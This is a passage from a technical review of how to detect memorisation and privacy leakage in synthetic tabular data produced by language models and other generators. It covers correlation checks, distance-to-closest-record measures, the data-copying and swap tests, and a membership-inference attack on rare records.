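Arguably, a model that reuses real values has only learned the column's vocabulary, much as a writer can use familiar words without having memorised a text. Some generators reuse values by design. *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (Massoli and Spagnuolo, 2026) describes one for official statistics that combines known categories and ranges of numbers but rejects any record that matches a real one in every column. Almost all the categories and ranges it generates therefore come from the training data, yet attempts to work out who was in that data did little better than chance.

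The vocabulary argument works for marital status but not for survey weights. There are too many possible weights to learn from a description of the census, and a new sample of people would have many weights that aren't in the file. A model that almost never generates a new weight has information about which weights happened to be in this table, which sampling from the true distribution wouldn't provide. This is memorisation by the definition used here. It is also a failure of learning, because the model treats the weights in the table as the only possible ones.

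The answer depends on the column's expected rate. If that rate is close to 100%, the copied-value rate can't distinguish a model that copies values from one that has learned the column's vocabulary. If the expected rate is much lower, a large excess that temperature can't explain is evidence of memorised values, but not of memorised records, because the values may appear in the wrong rows. Even a single memorised value can do harm. For example, a full name from a hospital table reveals that the person was a patient, even if the rest of the generated row is wrong.

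For California Housing, the overall rate of 99.53% means that at least 95.3% of the values GPT-3.5 generated in each column occur in the file. Median income has up to four decimal places, and Bordt and colleagues chose it for a completion test because its values are highly unique. If more than 4.7% of the rows have a median income that occurs only once, which seems very likely, then GPT-3.5 produced incomes found in the file more often than the true sampler would. Anyone could check this by counting those rows in the public file.

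## Do matching correlations show that the joint distribution was learned?

Matching correlations show that a generator doesn't fill each column independently, but not that it has learned the joint distribution. A generator that copies whole rows also has matching correlations, and so can one that gets the relationship between every pair of columns right but the relationships among three or more wrong. Bordt and colleagues relied on correlations to conclude that GPT-3.5 had learned how the features of California Housing are related, so that conclusion needs support from other evidence.

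### Comparing correlations pair by pair

The Pearson correlation of two numerical columns measures how closely their values follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. To run the check, one computes r for every pair of columns in the samples, does the same for the real data and compares the results. California Housing has nine numerical columns, and so 36 pairs.

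Bordt and colleagues did this with their 1,000 samples per dataset. The correlations agreed closely on California Housing and Kaggle Titanic but not on FICO or Scikit Diabetes, a second diabetes table that comes with a popular Python library. So knowing FICO's column names and formats was not enough to reproduce its correlations. Different units can't explain the failure on Scikit Diabetes, since rescaling a whole column doesn't change r.

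They judged the agreement by eye from plots. They suggest that a formal test could check whether the correlations have the same signs. This would be lenient, because anyone could guess that districts with more rooms have more bedrooms, and the column copier would get about half the signs right by chance.

Some disagreement is normal because of sampling error. With n samples, the standard error of a correlation is roughly (1 − ρ²)/√n, where ρ is the generator's true correlation. For 1,000 samples and a correlation near zero, this is about 0.03, so about one in 20 pairs of unrelated columns will show a correlation beyond ±0.06. Columns with extreme values can produce larger errors. *ORBIT* (2026), a genetics paper, also notes leftover correlations of order 1/√N in its simulated data.

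Temperature can have a larger effect. With the two values of each toy column coded as 0 and 1, Education and Occupation have a correlation of 0.60 in the population. A model that had learned this population exactly but sampled at temperature 0.7 would give the occupation Clerk to 88% of people whose education is School, instead of 80%, and the correlation would rise to 0.76. A strict comparison would reject this model even though it had learned the distribution.

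### Predicting the next value in a row

Bordt and colleagues also ran a *conditional completion test*. They gave the models the first few values of a real row and asked for the rest. They counted the predicted next value as valid if some real row began with the same values and had that value next. The baseline was a random draw from the next column's marginal distribution.

On Adult Income, both models beat the baseline on some features and at least matched it on all the others tested. On FICO, they completed some features well but did significantly worse than random draws on others. They had probably learned little about those features.

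Bordt and colleagues give four reasons a model might succeed at this test. It may have memorised all the rows, learned the conditional distribution from this dataset, transferred what it learned from similar datasets, or be good at predicting values in general. They think a model is unlikely to complete every feature well without having seen the dataset, because most tables contain some columns whose relationships occur in few other places. That is a reasonable argument that the model has seen the dataset, but it doesn't show whether the model memorised the rows or learned the relationships. The same four explanations apply to matching correlations.

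The baseline is also rather easy to beat. If a column has one value in 80% of rows and another in 20%, random draws are right 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, but always guessing the common value is right 80% of the time. A model could therefore beat the baseline without using the earlier values in the row. Always guessing the most common value would be a better baseline.

### The row copier passes

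For the toy table, one can work out the correlations that each reference generator would produce with unlimited samples:

| Source of rows | Education and Occupation | Occupation and Income | Education and Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training table | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| True sampler | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Row copier | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Column copier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Near-copier | 0 | −0.07 | 0 |

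The check detects the column copier, whose correlations are all zero. But the row copier matches the training table perfectly, better than the true sampler does, because it also reproduces the chance patterns in these four records. With thousands of training records, the true sampler would match closely too, and the check couldn't distinguish it from the row copier.

The near-copier fails only because the table has so few columns. It changes one of the four values in each record, so it alters any given pair of columns in half the records. If the table had 100 columns, changing one value per record would alter a given pair in only 2% of records, and the correlations would hardly change.

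GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both passed the check on OpenML Diabetes, where more than half their samples were copies of whole rows. GPT-3.5 also passed on California Housing, where almost none of its samples were copies. The correlations alone would not have revealed this difference.

For California Housing, the low best match and the correlations together rule out both copiers. But a generator could pass both checks using only the list of values in each column and the 36 correlations. The map of generated districts is some evidence that GPT-3.5 had learned more than this, because if the points had only the right correlation between longitude and latitude, some would fall in the Pacific and Nevada.

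The check covers much less of the Adult Income table, because only six of its 15 columns are numerical. That leaves 15 of the 105 possible pairs to check, unless someone assigns numbers to the categories. One of the six is the survey weight, which is almost unrelated to the others, so putting real weights in the wrong rows would barely change the correlations.

### Two coins and their exclusive-or

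Suppose that a table records two tosses of fair coins, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A third column is their *exclusive-or*, which is 1 if exactly one of the coins is heads. Four rows are possible, each with probability 1/4:

| First coin | Second coin | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third column has a one-half chance of being 1. Knowing only the first coin doesn't change that chance, because the outcome also depends on the second. *Contrasting with Symile* (2024) gives the short proof. Every pair of columns is therefore independent and all the correlations are zero, even though any two columns determine the third.

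A generator that tosses three independent coins also has correlations of zero, so it passes the correlation check. But it produces all eight combinations equally often, and half its rows are impossible. More general pairwise measures can't detect this either, because the two tables have the same joint distribution for every pair of columns. These measures include the comparison of joint frequencies that *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) uses for categorical columns and the mutual information measure in *Beyond Marginals* (2026).

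The example is extreme because, for three binary columns, the exclusive-or and its negation are the only cases in which the whole relationship is three-way, as *Information-theoretical analysis of the statistical dependencies among three variables* (2015) shows. Correlations can miss simpler errors too. In an example from *Beyond Marginals*, a generator matches the overall relationship between salary and department but gives engineers and administrators the same range of salaries. Correlations can also miss rare errors, which have little effect on an average over all rows. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions negative ages and children marked as married in data that otherwise match the original distribution.

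How much this matters depends on the table. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* (Tran, Backurs and colleagues, 2026) compared shallow decision trees, which can combine only a few columns, with deeper ones. On Adult and two other standard datasets, the extra depth typically changed accuracy by less than 1%, so relationships among many columns add little to predicting those tables' labels. Other relationships could still be complex.

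The effect was large on Artificial Characters, a dataset where deeper trees do much better. Classifiers trained on the real data reached 81% accuracy, compared with 23% for those trained on data from AIM, a privacy-protecting method that fits the frequencies of small groups of columns. Classifiers trained on data from the paper's own method reached 49%, although AIM reproduced combinations of up to three columns slightly better. Both methods add noise for privacy, which may explain part of the gap to the real data.

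Some evidence also comes from GPT-2, a small and now old language model from 2019. In *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data*, Cannon, Laird and colleagues (2025) trained it further on three tables, then compared *joint cumulants*, which extend correlation to larger groups of columns. For three columns, the cumulant is the average product of their deviations from their means. With heads as +1 and tails as −1, it is −1 for the exclusive-or table and 0 for three independent coins, so it distinguishes them.

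On Adult Income, GPT-2 reproduced the pairwise relationships fairly well, but a typical run reproduced only 56% of the third-order cumulants that stood out in the training data. That figure is rough because only nine cumulants stood out. The rates were 11% on a breast-cancer table and 22% on a credit table, but the training and held-out cumulants also differed on those two tables, so even a sampler that drew from the true distribution might have scored badly. The number of column groups also grows quickly with group size, since 30 columns form 435 pairs but 27,405 groups of four.

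### Stronger checks

Other checks compare whole rows. The table gives the result for each generator, assuming a large training table:

| Check | Column copier | Row copier | Independent coins in place of the exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise correlations | Fails | Passes | Pass |
| Logistic regression separating real from generated rows | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Flexible classifier separating real from generated rows | Fails | Passes | Fail |
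| Training on generated rows, testing on real ones | Fails | Passes | Fail |
| Likelihood of held-out records | Fails | Fails | Fail |

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes a test that labels the real rows 0 and the generated rows 1, mixes them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are equal, accuracy should stay near 50%. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) gives the variance of this accuracy as 1/(4n) for n test rows, so the standard error is 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 test rows. For the coins, the best possible classifier reaches 75% by labelling the impossible rows generated and all the others real.

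The result depends on the classifier. *Mixed-Type Tabular Data Synthesis with Score-based Diffusion in Latent Space* (2023) used logistic regression and found that the score separated generators better than column and pair scores did. But a logistic regression that receives each column separately can only add up evidence from single columns, so it does no better than chance if every column has the right frequencies. It would therefore pass the column copier, which fails even the correlation check. A deep decision tree or a neural network can use combinations of columns.

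Copying doesn't raise the accuracy when the real rows are the training rows, because the same rows appear under both labels. The 2023 paper reports a similar result for SMOTE, which makes new rows by interpolating between training rows. SMOTE scored high, which the paper calls unsurprising.

The exception is a classifier that gives each row the label of its nearest neighbour. When rows have been copied, a real row's nearest neighbour is often its own copy, which has the opposite label, so accuracy falls well below 50%. An analyst who looks only for accuracy above 50% would miss this sign of copying. Meehan and colleagues report that, of several popular tests, only this one detected extreme copying.

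The standard check, according to Cannon and colleagues, is to train on generated rows and test on real ones. One trains a classifier on the generated rows for a practical task, such as predicting income, and compares it with a classifier trained on real rows. The row copier passes because its output consists of real rows. A generator can also pass if the relationships it gets wrong are irrelevant to the task.

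People do exploit this weakness of quality scores. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) reports on an image-generation contest in which almost all the entries that the organisers removed involved intentional memorisation of the training set.

Likelihood on held-out records is the only check in the table that the row copier fails. The score is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives each held-out record, so lower is better. For the first three columns of the toy table, the true sampler scores about 2.4 bits per record, and a model that samples each column independently with the right frequencies scores 3. The row copier's score is infinite because it gives probability zero to the 28% of held-out records whose combination of values isn't in its table.

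This check needs records the model hasn't seen and the model's token probabilities, which Bordt and colleagues didn't have. A good score doesn't rule out some copying. A model that repeated stored rows 10% of the time and otherwise sampled the population perfectly would lose at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, per held-out record. The true sampler scores about 15.7 bits over the toy table's four columns, so the loss would be less than 1%.

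## How close must a generated record be to a real one before it counts as a copy?

How close a generated record must be to count as a copy depends on the data. A generator that has memorised nothing will often reproduce a whole training record by chance if the table is small and contains only yes-or-no answers, while a match on half the columns may already be suspicious in a table of precise measurements. Statistical tests use held-out records as the baseline instead of a fixed distance, and some have a known error rate.

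### Best match and distance to closest record

Best match, the number of values shared with the most similar training record, has a counterpart in the *distance to closest record* (DCR). This is a generated record's distance to the nearest record in another dataset, usually the training data. For tables, a common choice is the *Hamming distance*, which is the number of columns in which two records differ. With d columns, the two measures then carry the same information:

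DCR = d − best match

GPT-3.5's samples for Adult Income match their closest real record on an average of 13.3 out of 15 variables, so their average distance to closest record (DCR) is 1.7. *Mimicking clinical trials with synthetic acute myeloid leukemia patients* describes this distance as the number of variables that would have to change to turn a synthetic patient into a real one.

The two measures can differ because many analysts sort numbers into ranges before computing the DCR. The leukaemia study used ten ranges per numeric column. If the survey weights 187,204 and 203,518 fell into the same range, the generated census row that shared nine of ten values with a real man's record would have a DCR of zero.

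Other studies use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which depends on each column's units. The two weights differ by 16,314, so without rescaling, that difference would far exceed any difference in age or working hours. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) recommends comparing DCRs with a baseline from real data, because their absolute values depend on the distance measure and scaling.

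### How close does chance bring a record?

For a simple table, one can work out the best match of the true sampler exactly. Let s be the probability that a fresh record agrees with one particular training record in at least t columns. If the table has n independent training records and s is the same for every fresh record, then

P(best match ≥ t) = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

since the best match falls short of t only if all n records do. With d independent columns that each have k equally likely values, s comes from the binomial distribution:

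s = Σ C(d, i) × (1/k)ⁱ × (1 − 1/k)ᵈ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = t to d

where C(d, i) is the number of ways to choose i columns out of d.

Suppose there are 1,000 training records, each with ten independent columns that take one of two equally likely values. A fresh record equals a given training record with probability 1/1,024, so it equals at least one of them with probability 1 − (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 62%. Sampling from the true distribution would therefore produce "copies" most of the time. With ten equally likely values per column, an exact match would be extremely rare, but a fresh record would still match some training record in at least 5 columns with probability of about 0.80. The probability is 0.14 for at least 6 columns and 0.009 for at least 7.

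The same formula gives the true sampler's average best match for other table sizes:

| Training records | 2 values per column (1 bit) | 10 values per column (3.3 bits) | 100 values per column (6.6 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.7 of 10 | 3.9 of 10 | 1.4 of 10 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 3.2 |

The best match gets closer as the number of records grows, because each record is another chance of a close match, and less close as the entropy of the columns rises. With ten possible values per column, making the table ten times larger adds a little less than one matching value.

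In real tables, some values are more common than others, so two records agree in a column with probability Σp², which can be high even if the column has many possible values. Columns also depend on each other. If two people have the same education, for example, their numerical education codes match too, which makes very high best matches more common. It is therefore safer to measure the baseline on real records than to calculate it.

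### Could temperature explain the Adult Income scores?

On Adult Income, a real row's best match among the other real rows agrees with it on an average of 12.7 of 15 columns. The average can be this high without people being very similar, because the training file has 32,561 rows. If nobody matched on the survey weight and the other 14 columns were independent, a 38% chance of agreement in each would be enough for an average of about 12.7. With only 1,000 rows, the same columns would give 11.3. A baseline computed on a small sample of the file would therefore have made GPT-3.5's 13.3 look much more suspicious than it is.

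Bordt and colleagues drew their samples at a temperature of 0.7, which can raise the best match even if the model has stored no training records. In an example with 1,000 training records and ten independent columns, each column has one value with probability 55% and nine others with 5% each. A record drawn from the true distribution matches its closest training record in 7.1 columns on average. A model that has learned only these probabilities, and learned them exactly, gives the common value 77% of the time at temperature 0.7, and the average rises to 8.5. Close to temperature zero, it always produces the record made up of the ten common values, and the average is 9.9.

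The 1.4-value increase is more than twice the 0.6 excess that needs explaining for GPT-3.5. So low temperature alone could plausibly account for the Adult Income score, although the invented table doesn't show that it did. On California Housing, GPT-3.5's average at the same temperature was 3.1, against 3.07 for real rows. This may be because the table has many columns of fairly precise numbers. Temperature has no effect on a column whose values are all equally likely.

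Lowering the sampling temperature can make generated records match real ones more closely without leaking more about them. *Risk In Context* (2025) studied language models that write tables after seeing real rows in the prompt. Lower temperatures concentrated the output in common categories and the middle of numeric ranges, but the study's leakage score barely changed, going from 0.814 to 0.811 when the temperature was lowered to 0.1. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

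### Fixed cut-offs

Despite these chance effects, many studies use a fixed rule. *A Closer Look on Memorization in Tabular Diffusion Model* (2025) counts a generated record as memorised if its distance to the nearest training record is less than one third of its distance to the second nearest. The rule comes from image research, where *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models via Basin Geometry* (2026) still uses it. Its advantage is that it adapts to how crowded the data are around each record, but it doesn't account for how often the true sampler would produce records that also count as memorised.

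In the table of ten two-valued columns, 37% of the true sampler's outputs match exactly one of the 1,000 training records. For these outputs, the distance to the nearest record is zero and the distance to the second nearest is not, so the rule labels them as memorised even though none was copied.

The rule can also miss real copies. A record that differs in one value from a training record has a nearest Hamming distance of 1, so the rule flags it only if the second-nearest record differs in at least four values. On Adult Income, a real row differs from its closest neighbour in 2.3 values on average, so the rule would miss many of the near-copier's records. It does even worse on repeated training records, which are the ones a model is most likely to store. If a record occurs twice, a near-copy is equally far from both occurrences, so the ratio is 1 and the rule doesn't flag it.

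Another kind of rule is based on the closest few per cent of records. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) describes a common privacy test that compares the 5th percentile of the synthetic data's distances to the training data with the same percentile for held-out records. GPT-4 would fail on California Housing because 10.4% of its samples were exact copies. GPT-3.5's single copy per 1,000 samples would hardly change the percentile. Passing such a test also doesn't rule out leaks in which no generated record is close to the affected person's record.

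It also matters whether the comparison starts from the real records or the generated ones. Wang, Cardenas and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Generative Models on Tabular Transportation Data*, start from the real ones. They find the nearest synthetic record to each training record and each held-out record, then divide a chosen percentile of the training distances by the same percentile of the held-out distances. A ratio below 1 suggests overfitting. This shows how many real people have a close match, whereas the usual DCR shows how many generated records do. GPT-4's copies on California Housing were largely of the same ten rows, or 0.05% of the file, so they would not change this ratio unless the percentile was tiny.

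In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2025) tested such measures by inserting known proportions of real records into synthetic tables. The measured risk usually rose in proportion, though a high share of categorical columns could amplify it. This is evidence that the measures respond to copying, but it doesn't establish what score to expect when nothing has been copied.

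### The data-copying test

Meehan and colleagues replaced the fixed cut-off with a statistical test. It needs three sets of records: the training data, held-out records and generated records. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that the test tries to reject, here that a generated record is equally likely to be nearer or farther from the training data than a held-out one. The steps are:

1. For every generated and every held-out record, find the distance to the nearest training record.
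2. Compare each generated record with each held-out record, and count the pairs in which the generated record's distance is larger. Call this count U.
3. With g generated and h held-out records there are gh pairs, so the null hypothesis predicts U = gh/2. Convert the difference into a standard score:

Z = (U − gh/2) / √(gh(g + h + 1)/12)

For example, if the generated distances are 1, 3 and 4 and the held-out distances are 2, 5 and 7, the generated distance is larger in only two of the nine pairs. Three records per set are too few for a conclusion, since the normal approximation needs more than 20 in each. With 500 records in each set and the generated distance larger in 40% of pairs, Z is about −5.5. If the null hypothesis were true, a Z below −5 would occur about three times in ten million. Strongly negative values suggest copying, and strongly positive ones suggest that the model fits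 the data poorly.

A single score can hide copying, because a model may copy some kinds of record and produce poor imitations of others. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divide the data into clusters, compute Z in each cluster and average the scores, weighted by each cluster's share of the held-out records. This requires plenty of held-out data. In an experiment with images from BigGAN, an image generator, they had only 50 test images per class, so they could use just three clusters.

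The formula assumes that no two distances are equal, but Hamming distances can tie. In the table of two-valued columns with 1,000 training records, nearly every fresh record has a DCR of 0 or 1, and 53% of pairs tie. If we counted only the pairs in which the generated distance is strictly larger, the true sampler would get a share of 23% and, with 500 records of each kind, a score of about −14. The test for a table therefore has to count each tie as one half and adjust the standard deviation.

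### Copying defined one record at a time

*Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri, 2023), two of whose authors also worked on the original test, gives an example that defeats it. The generator in the example repeats training points with slight noise 40% of the time and otherwise draws from a blurred version of the true distribution. The blurred points are unusually far from the training data, which offsets the closeness of the copies, so the overall score does not reveal the copying.

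Their alternative defines copying separately for each training record x. Let p be the true distribution and q the model's. A generated record is a copy of x if there is a ball around x, meaning all records within some distance of it, that satisfies three conditions:

- the generated record is inside the ball;
- the model generates records in the ball at least λ times as often as the true distribution does, so q(ball) ≥ λ × p(ball);
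- the ball is small, with p(ball) ≤ γ.

The analyst chooses λ and γ. The *copy rate* is the share of the model's outputs that are copies of a training record. The true sampler has a copy rate of zero because q equals p in every ball. In the example, the copies can no longer go undetected because of the blurred points.

We can apply the definition to the toy population using the values from their experiments, λ = 20 and γ = 0.00025. Record 1 (School, Clerk, Low, 4817) has a true probability of 0.32/10,000, or 0.000032. The row copier produces it 25% of the time, almost 8,000 times its true probability. The row copier's copy rate is 100%.

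The definition of copying is precise, but it leaves the choice of distance to whoever applies it, and the near-copier's rate depends on that choice. If every column counts equally, a ball that includes records one value away from record 1 must also include every record with School, Clerk and Low, whatever its Number. These records make up 32% of the population, far more than γ allows, so the copy rate is about zero. If a difference in Number counts for much more than a difference in any other column, a small ball can contain only records with the Number 4817. The near-copier's rate is then 75%, which is how often it leaves the Number unchanged.

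To estimate the copy rate, Bhattacharjee and colleagues search for the largest ball around each training point that meets the conditions, then draw new samples and count how many fall into these balls. The model's probabilities are easy to estimate by generating more samples, but the true probabilities are harder because small balls contain hardly any real points. The method therefore extrapolates from larger balls, assuming that probability shrinks as a fixed power of the radius.

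In tests on two-dimensional data with 2,000 training points, the method detected copying at every share of copied output tested, from 10% to 40%, and found none in a perfect generator. The 2020 test never detected copying without clusters, and with 20 clusters it detected copying only when the share was 30% or 40%.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that without a bound on smoothness, a detector could need arbitrarily much data. Categorical columns break their smoothness assumption because Hamming distances take only whole-number values. One could instead count the held-out records in each ball, but with γ = 0.00025, even a ball of the maximum size would contain on average only one of every 4,000 held-out records.

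### A model can fail the data-copying test without seeing the training data

Majhi and Bagchi object that a model can get a low score without copying, by generating only typical records. They simulated ten-dimensional data from a standard bell curve, with 200 training points, 200 held-out points and 500 generated points. Three of the simulated models didn't use the training set and differed only in how widely their samples were spread. A fourth copied 20% of its samples from the training set. The last column gives the p-value from their *swap test*. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, so a small value is evidence against that hypothesis.

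| Model | Average distance to training set (2.14 for held-out points) | Data-copying score Z | p-value in the swap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Correct spread, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Too widely spread, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Correct spread, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The model that copied nothing received a far more extreme score than the one that copied a fifth of its output. More samples would not help, because Majhi and Bagchi prove that the score of such a concentrated model goes to minus infinity as the number of samples grows.

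The test correctly rejects the hypothesis that generated and held-out records are equally close to the training data, but copying is only one possible reason for the difference. This objection also applies to the BigGAN result. Meehan and colleagues varied a setting called truncation, which, like a low temperature, limits the output to typical images. The score stayed well below zero until they almost removed the limit. They interpreted this as too much probability near the training images, but concentrating the output on typical images could have been enough to produce the low scores. Researchers still use the overall score. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), for instance, treats strongly negative values as a sign of copying.

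### The swap test

The remedy is to check whether generated records are closer to the training data than to other real records. In their 2021 journal paper, *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, Platzer and Reutterer randomly split each table in half, trained generators on one half, and counted how many synthetic records were closer to that half than to the held-out half, with ties divided equally. The expected share is 50% if the synthetic records are no closer to the training data than to the held-out data. Across four tables, six of seven generators came close to 50%, but records from the seventh, synthpop, were systematically too close to the training data. *RelDiff* (2025) uses the same share and calls it the DCR score.

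The remaining question is how far from 50% is too far. Platzer and Reutterer generated 50,000 records per table, and if these were independent, the standard error would be only 0.2 percentage points. But they are all compared with the same two halves of the real data. If one half happens to contain a record in a spot where many synthetic records fall, thousands of them may be closer to that half for that reason alone. The true uncertainty is therefore larger and hard to express as a formula.

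The swap test measures it directly:

1. Choose a score for how much more the generated records resemble the training records than the held-out ones. The share above is one example.
2. Compute it with the true labels.
3. Put the training and held-out records together, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and call one of them "training". Compute the score again with the same generated records.
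4. Repeat this B times and calculate

p = (1 + number of relabellings that score at least as high as the true labels) / (1 + B)

If the model's output doesn't depend on which records were in the training half, the true labels are another random division. Their score is then equally likely to take any rank among all the scores, so the chance that p is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%. This is true for any score, any distance and any number of records. The test also remains valid when there are ties, so it suits tables well. With 199 relabellings, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

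The concentrated model in the simulation passes because its samples are unusually close to all the real points, whatever their labels.

### Results on 29 image generators

A small p-value shows that the output depends on the particular training records, but that dependence isn't always copying. Majhi and Bagchi studied the difference using 29 small image generators of three types, trained on between 50 and 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs. They drew 500 samples from each generator and counted a sample as a copy if its distance to a training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images.

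By this standard, four generators were copying at least a fifth of their output. Another 24 copied essentially nothing, with at most six copies each. The remaining one made 24 copies, and they set it aside as a borderline case. All the tests detected the four copiers but differed on the others:

| Test | Flagged among the 24 that don't copy |
|---|---|
| Data-copying score, compared with a normal distribution | 10 |
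| Share of samples nearest to a training image, swap test | 7 |
| Data-copying score, swap test | 5 |
| Count of near-duplicates, swap test | 0 |

The count in the last row is the number of samples within the copying distance of a training image, minus the number within that distance of a held-out image. Small differences in average closeness, which overfitting can cause without any copying, don't affect it. For example, 83.6% of the samples from one generative adversarial network trained on 50 images were closer to a training image than to a held-out one, so the nearest-image share gave a p-value of 0.011. The generator had clearly adapted to its training set, but none of its 500 samples was a copy. If no sample comes within the copying distance of any real image, the count is zero under every relabelling and p is 1.

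The seven flags on the nearest-image share are therefore probably correct as evidence that the generators depended on their particular training images, and are false alarms only if read as evidence of copying.

The count scored perfectly partly because the study used the same cut-off to decide which generators were copiers. In a more independent test, Majhi and Bagchi took a model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 samples with slightly noisy copies of training images. The count detected ten copies in every run, while the nearest-image share needed about fifty to be reliable. Ten copies can shift that share by only about one percentage point, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. The count of near-duplicates is normally close to zero, so ten are easy to detect.

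The choice of cut-off still affects the result. Majhi and Bagchi varied it from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical spacing on six borderline generators, and the result of the count changed for three of them. The strictest cut-off missed a generator that had copied, and the loosest flagged two that had copied nothing. They recommend a related score that adds up the results for all cut-offs below the chosen one. This score was somewhat steadier and flagged one of the 24, about what one expects from a test with a 5% error rate.

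Many of the copies were repeats. One model trained on 200 images produced 401 copies in 500 samples, but of only 128 different images.

### Using the swap test on tables and text

The swap test is not specific to images, but the near-duplicate count needs a new definition of closeness for tabular data. On Adult Income, real rows differ from their nearest neighbour in 2.3 columns on average. If the median is similar, a threshold of a quarter of the median would be about 0.6 columns, so only exact copies would count and the near-copier would go undetected. On California Housing, the average is about 6.9 columns, so the same rule would allow one difference.

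For tables, the unpredictable columns are probably better to use. In the invented census table, the score could be the number of generated rows that share the survey weight and at least six other values with the same training row, minus the same count for held-out rows. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, and it would still count if the marital status were wrong. The swap test remains valid for such a score as long as the analyst chooses it without looking at which records were in the training half.

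The split is harder to get right than the score. It must be random and made before training, and the model must never see the held-out records. A hospital that trains a language model further on a private table can meet these conditions by holding back a random part of the table. It can then compare that part with an equally large random sample of the training rows. The sizes should be equal if the score is the share of generated records whose closest real record is a training row. With 40,000 training rows and 20,000 held-out ones, the numbers that Wang and colleagues used for their ratio, that share would be about two thirds even for the true sampler. If the hospital assigned whole families or all of a patient's visits to one side of the split, the relabelling must also move them together.

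GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have trained on all of a public dataset, including Adult Income's separate 16,281-row test file. If someone split California Housing at random after the models were trained, the ten opening rows that GPT-4 kept copying would be spread across both halves. Its copies would match each half about equally often, so the swap test would probably give a high p-value, which would not be evidence against memorisation.

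Using newer records as the held-out set creates the opposite problem, because a model's output can resemble the training data more than the held-out records just because the world has changed in between. Majhi and Bagchi had a similar difficulty with Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator for which no random split exists. In place of held-out images, they used training images that the model hadn't memorised, but the data-copying score, calibrated by relabelling, still flagged images generated from ordinary captions. The two sets of real images evidently differed in some way besides memorisation.

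For text, a measure such as the longest run of words that two passages share would replace matching columns. The split should be by document, because passages from the same document resemble each other, and any held-out document quoted in the training data must be removed. When a random split is impossible, the held-out passages must at least match the training passages in source, date and topic. A poorer match makes the p-value less reliable.

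## How can records leak when no generated record is close to them?

A model can reproduce one rare value from a person's record and get most of the other values wrong. The generated record is then far from the real one when whole rows are compared, but the rare value can still show that the person was in the training data. A language model can also copy long strings of digits into numbers much larger or smaller than the originals. So a large distance to closest record (DCR) is not good evidence that a model has memorised nothing.

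### One rare value among many common ones

Hamming distance gives every column the same weight. Suppose a table has 15 columns and only one person in it comes from the Netherlands. One generated record has her country and five of her other values, so it differs from her record in nine columns. Another has the United States as its country but shares 12 of her other values, so it differs in only three. The second record is closer, although it reveals nothing about her if those 12 values are common. The record with her country has no effect on her distance to the closest generated record.

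The column copier leaks in exactly this way. If it writes as many records as the training table has, n, each record has a 1/n chance of containing her country. The chance that the value appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 63%

for any large table. If her record is not in the training table, the value never appears. Someone who knows that she is the only candidate can therefore infer from a single occurrence that she was in the data, even though the rest of that row comes from other people.

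*The DCR Delusion* reports a case from the Adult Income dataset. Only one of the 48,842 people in the full dataset has the native country "Holland-Netherlands". CTGAN, a neural network that generates tables, included this value in 92% of its synthetic tables when it had trained on that person's record, and in none when it had not. All the tables passed the distance tests, and the synthetic records containing the value were not the closest ones to the real record.

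A search for values that occur only once would catch this leak but miss a rare combination of common values. Membership inference is more flexible because a classifier can learn which values or combinations reveal a person.

### Testing for leaks with membership inference

The attack in *The DCR Delusion* targets one record at a time:

1. Draw 1,000 training tables from other data with the same distribution, and put the target record in half of them.
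2. Train a generator on each table and let it write a synthetic table. These generators are called *shadow models*.
3. In each synthetic table, count the records that match the target in various randomly chosen sets of columns.
4. Train a classifier to tell from these counts whether the generator had seen the target.
5. Test the classifier on the output of 1,000 further generators, half of which trained on the target.

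The attack's score is the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the probability that the classifier scores a random table made with the target higher than a random table made without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The attack reached 0.94 for the person from the Netherlands. Simply checking whether the table contains the Netherlands would do about as well. It would be right for 92% of the tables made with the record and all of those made without it, which gives an AUC of 0.96.

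The study tested three generators on each of three tables. The generators were IndHist, which fills each column independently, as the column copier does; BayNet, which models how columns depend on each other; and CTGAN. The tables were Adult Income, a Portuguese bank's marketing records and a sample of the 2011 census of England and Wales. For each combination of generator and table, the experimenters attacked 100 unusual records and applied three distance tests. One test used the DCR, another used the ratio of the nearest to the second-nearest distance, and the third used the number of exact copies.

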